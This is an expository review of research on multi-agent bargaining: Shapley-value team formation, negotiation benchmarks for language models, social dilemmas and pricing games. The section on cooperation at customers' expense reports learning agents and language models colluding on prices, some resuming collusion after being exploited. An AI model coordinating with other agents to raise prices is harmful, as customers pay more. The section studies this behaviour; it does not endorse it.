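Knowing more about a partner does not automatically lead to better deals, even when nobody lies. Tabacof and Joglekar cite *Counterparty Modeling Is Not Strategy* (2026), by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues. The paper found that language models accurately infer what their counterpart wants but fail to turn this into trades that compensate one side for conceding to the other. In the item example, such a model would realize that player 2 cares most about the book but would not offer the book in exchange for the hats.

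Hua and colleagues found something similar when they taught models to write down what the partner wanted and what it would do next. Models that were better at predicting the partner's next action got better results, but skill at inferring the partner's preferences was not linked to better results. A buyer choosing between offering $30 and $35 needs to know which offers the seller will refuse, and that depends only partly on the seller's limit.

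## Which findings hold in other games

Knowing what a seller will refuse is useful only in games where the seller can refuse. Nearly all the experiments so far have used such games, and most have had just two players. Three kinds of finding could carry over to other games, and it helps to consider them separately. A method carries over if the same way of training also works in the new game. A pattern of behavior carries over if agents there make similar demands, concessions and mistakes. A ranking carries over if the agents that did best in one game also do best in the other.

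### Two proposers and one responder

Li and colleagues tested their Nash-product method with three players in Colored Trails, a trading game on a board of colored tiles. Each player holds colored chips and wants to get close to a flag. Moving to a neighboring tile costs one chip of that tile's color. Before anyone moves, two proposers each offer a trade to a responder, who can accept one offer or neither. The responder sees everyone's chips, but the proposers cannot see each other's. A player's score is

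10t − 25d,

where t is the number of chips it has left and d is its distance from the flag. Its payoff is the amount by which its score rises during the game. An extra step towards the flag adds 25 points and uses up a chip worth 10, so exchanging a useless chip for a useful one gains a player 15 points. A proposer who asks for too much can lose the trade to its rival, even if the responder would have gained from it.

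Li and colleagues compared 16 solvers, the rules that PSRO uses to choose training opponents from its existing policies. They measured how far the outcomes were from the nearest efficient ones, on boards that the agents had not met in training. Solvers based on the Nash product took five of the six best places, and the best of them beat the next solver by three points. (The list of 16 contains only four such solvers, so the count may include one solver used with two training algorithms.)

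The method therefore works with a third player, at least for finding efficient trades. Distance from efficiency does not show how the players shared the gains or whether any player could have done better with another strategy.

### Sharing the gains when a player can be left out

In Colored Trails, one proposer always goes without a trade. Most deals among three or more players carry a risk of being left out, which changes what each player can demand. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) studied this risk with five agents. Each agent has a weight, and a team succeeds if its members' combined weight reaches a quota. In the paper's Propose-Accept game, one agent proposes a team and how to divide one unit of reward among its members. If every member accepts, the game ends and the other agents get nothing. If any member refuses,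 the next proposer is chosen at random.

Bachrach and colleagues compared what the agents earned with the Shapley value, a measure of each player's power. Imagine that the players join a team one at a time in a random order. The player whose arrival turns a losing team into a winning one is pivotal. A player's Shapley value is the fraction of all orders in which it is pivotal:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

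The sum covers all n! orders of the n players, S is the set of players who joined before player i, and v is 1 for a winning team and 0 for a losing one. Like the Nash bargaining solution, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. Interchangeable players must get equal shares, a player who never adds anything must get nothing, and when two games are combined by adding their values, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in the two games.

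In an example adapted from Bachrach and colleagues, three parties need 51 of 100 seats to form a government. The table shows which party is pivotal in each order for two election results:

| Order of joining | A has 49 seats, B 49, C 2 | A has 50 seats, B 49, C 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |

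In the first parliament, any two parties can govern, so each is pivotal in two of the six orders and has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the second, one seat has moved from C to A, so B and C can no longer govern together. A's value doubles to 2/3, and B and C each have 1/6, although B has 49 times as many seats as C.

Agents that learned independently beat hand-written bots, and their average shares closely matched the Shapley value. Bachrach and colleagues trained a network of similar size to predict the Shapley value directly, and concluded that the small remaining gap was not due to a lack of capacity. The shares also matched the Shapley value in a second game, Team-Patches, where agents move around a grid and announce the share they demand. A team forms when agents on the same patch have enough weight and their demands add up to no more than one unit.

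The rules of Propose-Accept do not guarantee this match. Suppose that the parties in the first parliament are very patient. Each expects 1/3 on average if talks continue, so the proposer offers 1/3 to one partner and keeps 2/3. The third party gets nothing from that deal, but over many games each still averages 1/3. In the second parliament, B and C compete to be A's partner. If delay multiplies the reward by δ and players use the same strategy in every round, A's average equilibrium share is

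(2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ).

That is 73% when δ is 0.9 and 96% when δ is 0.99, while the Shapley value stays at 67%. Games with one patient, indispensable player would therefore be a harder test of the match.

### Agreements made of many commitments

The item game ends with a single agreement, but Benac and colleagues designed larger games in which players build an agreement from many small commitments. Ten players can commit to actions, and 15 goals depend on those commitments. Each player benefits if certain goals are met and loses if others are. On each turn, one player makes an offer to another. Nobody can withdraw a commitment, and players receive their payoffs only at the end.

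The players know each other's preferences, so the hard part is judging a half-finished agreement. Benac and colleagues tried three rules for this. Suppose a commitment advances both a goal the player wants and a goal that would hurt the player. The immediate rule compares the two effects as they stand now. The optimistic rule assumes the wanted goal will be met anyway, so it counts mainly the harm. The worst-case rule assumes others may cause the harm anyway, so it puts more weight on the benefit.

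In small games, where a computer can work out exact play, the best rule depended on the goals. The immediate rule came closest to exact play when benefits and harms were balanced, the optimistic rule when most goals were harmful, and the worst-case rule when most were beneficial. The larger games have too many possibilities for an exact solution, so the table shows how much the players' total payoff improved compared with not negotiating:

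| Game | Immediate rule | Optimistic rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, interests opposed | 14.5 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Mostly harmful, interests opposed | 5.7 | 12.4 | −185.8 |
| Mostly beneficial, interests opposed | 46.9 | −260.5 | 53.7 |
| Mostly beneficial, interests aligned | 3.1 | −252.6 | −3.9 |
| Five climate games | 18.9 | −82.7 | 26.6 |

The small games predicted the best rule in the larger games when the players' interests were opposed. They failed to predict it when most goals were beneficial and the players' interests were aligned, which looks like the easiest setting. In that setting, the worst-case rule left the players worse off than if they had not negotiated.

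The climate games come from position papers that people wrote while playing countries in a negotiation exercise. Benac and colleagues used a language model to turn the papers into goals and commitments. Most goals were beneficial and the interests were opposed, and the worst-case rule came first, as we would expect from the smaller games. With only five climate games, though, its lead over the immediate rule is within the margin of error.

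Trained agents did much worse. In large balanced games with opposed interests, a policy trained with PPO reduced the total payoff by 46.0 compared with not negotiating. A second learning method reduced it by 44.7, while the immediate rule raised it by 7.6. The comparison favors the rules because they can use the full description of the game, while the learners saw only past games and their final payoffs. Still, PPO's ability to learn the item game is little evidence that it can learn to assemble an agreement among ten players.

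### Language models in a six-party negotiation

Rankings can change even between games that look almost the same. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which six parties negotiate over five issues in a construction project. Each party has a private score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimums, including both parties with a veto. The benchmark has several games with different scores, but each has 720 possible deals, of which 55 to 57 would pass.

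The table shows how often three language models reached a passing deal in 20 attempts per game. It also shows results for a simple program in which each party takes the latest deal and changes issues in its own favor, in random order, until the deal meets its minimum.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5 72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
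| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

Mistral-Small reached far more deals than GPT-4o mini in the original game, but it reached none in game 3, where GPT-4o mini reached deals in 11 of 20 attempts. The simple program beat all three models in games 2 and 3. The models date from 2024, so their results don't show how well current models perform, but one game would be a poor basis for ranking newer models too.

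Results also depend on the prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four optional parts of the instructions, such as asking a model to plan ahead. In the original game, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. Qwen did better with every combination, but its lead varied from 20 to 85 percentage points.

The effect of greed depended on which party was greedy. When the party with a veto and the final proposal pursued only its own score, Qwen's success rate fell from 85% to 50%. When a party without a veto did the same, Qwen's success rate rose from 85% to 95%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 55% to 80%. In the original benchmark, however, the same change reduced GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 57%. A deal needs only five parties, so a single party without a veto cannot block it by holding out. In a two-player game, both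 players have a veto, which may be why stubbornness was much more consistently harmful there.

### Games without offers

Other experiments use games without negotiation. Konicki and colleagues tested their training method on GenGoof, a simplified relative of the card game Goofspiel. In each of three rounds, both players see the result of a random draw and then choose one of four actions without seeing the other's choice. Every combination of draw and actions gives each player a random reward between 0 and 10.

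The advantage of training new PSRO policies against subgame perfect equilibria does not depend on bargaining. PSRO sometimes learned faster this way in the item game, and the same was true in GenGoof at the two settings that worked best overall. At those settings, the simplified game tree included the random draw from only the first round or the first two rounds.

GenGoof suits this kind of training. At the start of every round, both players know everything that has happened, so each round begins a new subgame. The full item game has almost no subgames. But the choice of equilibrium may matter less in GenGoof. An ordinary solver's worst regret in any subgame was roughly ten times that of the subgame perfect solver, compared with a thousand times in bargaining.

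Li and colleagues' Nash-product solvers had more mixed results outside bargaining. An appendix to their study compares the 16 solvers on 12 standard games, including versions of poker, a two-player form of bridge, and Battleship. It reports how far the resulting strategies were from equilibrium and, for games where the players' combined payoff can vary, how large that payoff was.

| Type of game | Closest to equilibrium | Highest combined payoff |
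|---|---|---|
| Competitive games such as poker | Regret matching, replicator dynamics, ADIDAS | Total is fixed in zero-sum games |
| Sheriff (mixed interests) | Regret matching, replicator dynamics | Nash product, total payoff |
| Tiny Bridge (shared payoff) | Not singled out | Nash product, total payoff, regret matching, replicator dynamics |

Regret matching favors policies that would have given a player better results earlier. The replicator solver uses a version of the population equation from the ultimatum game simulations and keeps every policy in the mixture. ADIDAS approximates one particular equilibrium.

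The formula for the Nash product explains much of this pattern. If the disagreement payoffs are zero and two players each receive u, their Nash product is u², so maximizing it also maximizes their total payoff. If one player wins u and the other loses u, the product is −u², which is highest when they draw, whether they play well or badly. The solvers that did best in bargaining therefore also did well where players could gain together, but they were not the best at finding an equilibrium.

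Sheriff does include an offer. A smuggler hides illegal goods and offers a bribe, and the sheriff either accepts it or inspects the cargo. Goods that get through are worth more to the smuggler than the fine is to the sheriff, so the two earn most together when smuggling succeeds. A high combined payoff would not be good for anyone the players were supposed to protect.

Li and colleagues used the same solver to choose training opponents and to form the final strategies, so their comparison doesn't separate a solver's effect on training from its effect on the final strategies. In three-player poker, replacing trained responses with exact best responses brought the strategies about ten times closer to equilibrium. A solver may therefore appear weak because of the policies it was given.

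### When agreeing does not bind

A deal in the item game requires both players' consent and binds them once they agree. Neither is true in a social dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested language models on four such games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with one player's payoffs:

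| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the partner does, even if both have just promised to cooperate. In the item game, a player who refuses a good deal loses its own share of it, so two selfish players both have a reason to agree.

By this test, Duque and colleagues' repeated item-division game is closer to a social dilemma than to a bargain, because no player can reject a division. Its results on greed and retaliation are probably a better guide to social dilemmas than those from Deal or No Deal.

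Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. In their own tests, recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games and about a fifth of the time in the other. Smithline and colleagues found the opposite pattern in item division, where better bargainers also tended to create more value. A skilled negotiator can find a deal that helps both sides, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a skilled player who cares only about its own payoff will defect.

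Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation worthwhile:

- Repetition: the same players continue with an 80% chance after each round.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and see their past behavior.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance what it will do.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each one does.

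For example, suppose a contract makes any player who defects pay the other 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1. If both players defect, their payments cancel out. The contract works by adding the consent and binding agreement that the dilemma lacks.

The table shows how much the models gained over universal defection, as a share of the possible gain. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

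| Rules | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23% to 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

These differences don't follow from theory alone. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, if reputation includes enough history and play is likely enough to continue. With an 80% chance of another round, cooperating forever in the prisoner's dilemma earns 10 points on average, while defecting once and facing defection from then on earns 7. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, so cooperation still depends on the models reaching the better equilibrium.

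Contracts and mediation make agreement easier because one good proposal can be enough. Each model proposes a contract or mediator, and all the models vote on the proposals. In most settings, the models unanimously approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time.

The ranking of models depended heavily on the mechanism, and also on the mix of opponents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off, earned the most with contracts and with repetition but the least with reputation. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned less than the small model Qwen3 30B when all the models were equally common, but it earned more once users had moved away from the weaker models, which had sometimes exploited it.

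### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Companies that compete on price face a similar dilemma, since each can gain by undercutting the other. If they avoid this, they earn more, but their customers pay more. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied pairs of programs that set prices repeatedly without communicating. They measured collusion as

(r̄ − rᴺ)/(rᴹ − rᴺ),

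where r̄ is the average profit, rᴺ is the profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium, and rᴹ is the profit if both charge the prices that maximize their joint profit. If competition earns each company 10 and full collusion 20, an average profit of 17 counts as 70% collusion.

Luo and colleagues compared strategies in a meta-game, much as Li and Wellman did for bargaining. Each strategy combined a type of pretrained policy with a rule for adapting it during play. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs, then had policies from different pairs play each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three months of trading if prices change every 15 minutes.

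The gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners also appeared in a market game. With equal costs, policies that had trained together could exceed 80% collusion with little or no adaptation. Policies from different training pairs reached about 70% in one equilibrium of the meta-game and about 50% in the most evenly mixed one. Without adaptation, some of these new pairings earned less than they would have under ordinary competition. Habits shared only with a training partner lead to lost deals in the item game, but in a market they can protect customers by making collusion harder, unless the companies get their programs from the same source.

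Small changes in costs also affected which strategies were best. When both companies had a unit cost of 1, one equilibrium was for both to start with a collusive but exploitable policy and adapt quickly. When both had a unit cost of 0.8, undercutting was more attractive, and both could instead settle on a less collusive policy that adapted slowly. Collusion did not last when one company's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. An earlier experiment found about 76% collusion with even more unequal costs, but it gave both companies the same learning algorithm and settings instead of letting each company choose the strategy that suited it.

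Luo and colleagues found no evidence that credible threats kept prices high in their trained pairs. Kamp and colleagues studied two-round bargaining, in which some of the learners' threats were not credible either.

The results also varied by algorithm. Upper confidence bound (UCB) learners favor actions whose payoffs could still turn out to be high. They colluded with their training partners, but an opponent that knew their policy could often exploit them. Language models that had colluded more before the test were more likely to resume colluding after being exploited.

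### The same total from different trades

Combined payoffs can obscure how the players behaved, even when the game affects no one else. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specially written programs in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other color, each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. The players take turns proposing to swap chips of one color for chips of another, and each makes three proposals. If both other players accept a proposal, the game randomly picks which one gets the trade.

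Suppose Ann values a blue chip at $0.20, Ben values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If Ann gives Ben five blue chips for three green ones, she gains $0.50 and he gains $3.00. If he gives her eight green chips instead, she gains $3.00 and he gains $0.50. Their combined gain is $3.50 either way. A group could also reach the same total through a few large trades and many refusals, or through many small trades that everyone accepts.

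Qian and colleagues ran 144 games with 216 people, in groups of three, and paid them according to their gains. They then gave the same starting positions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every set of values the other players might have and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. When another player accepts or refuses a trade, the agent rules out the values that do not fit that response.

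The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% of the greatest possible total gain, depending on the number of colors. With three colors, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o 62%, but they traded differently, which the totals alone don't show. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the other players, who were copies of itself and usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but other people refused them more often. The Bayesian agents made aggressive offers, which the others frequently refused.

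Each group contained only one kind of player, so the totals are not evidence of how any of them would do in a mixed group. GPT-4o lost little by making generous offers when its partners were equally generous, but a Bayesian agent would probably take advantage of those offers. The Bayesian agent also has a weakness, because it assumes that others accept any trade that leaves them better off. If a person refused a profitable trade because it seemed unfair, the agent would wrongly conclude that the trade would not have left that person better off, and might then make them a better offer.
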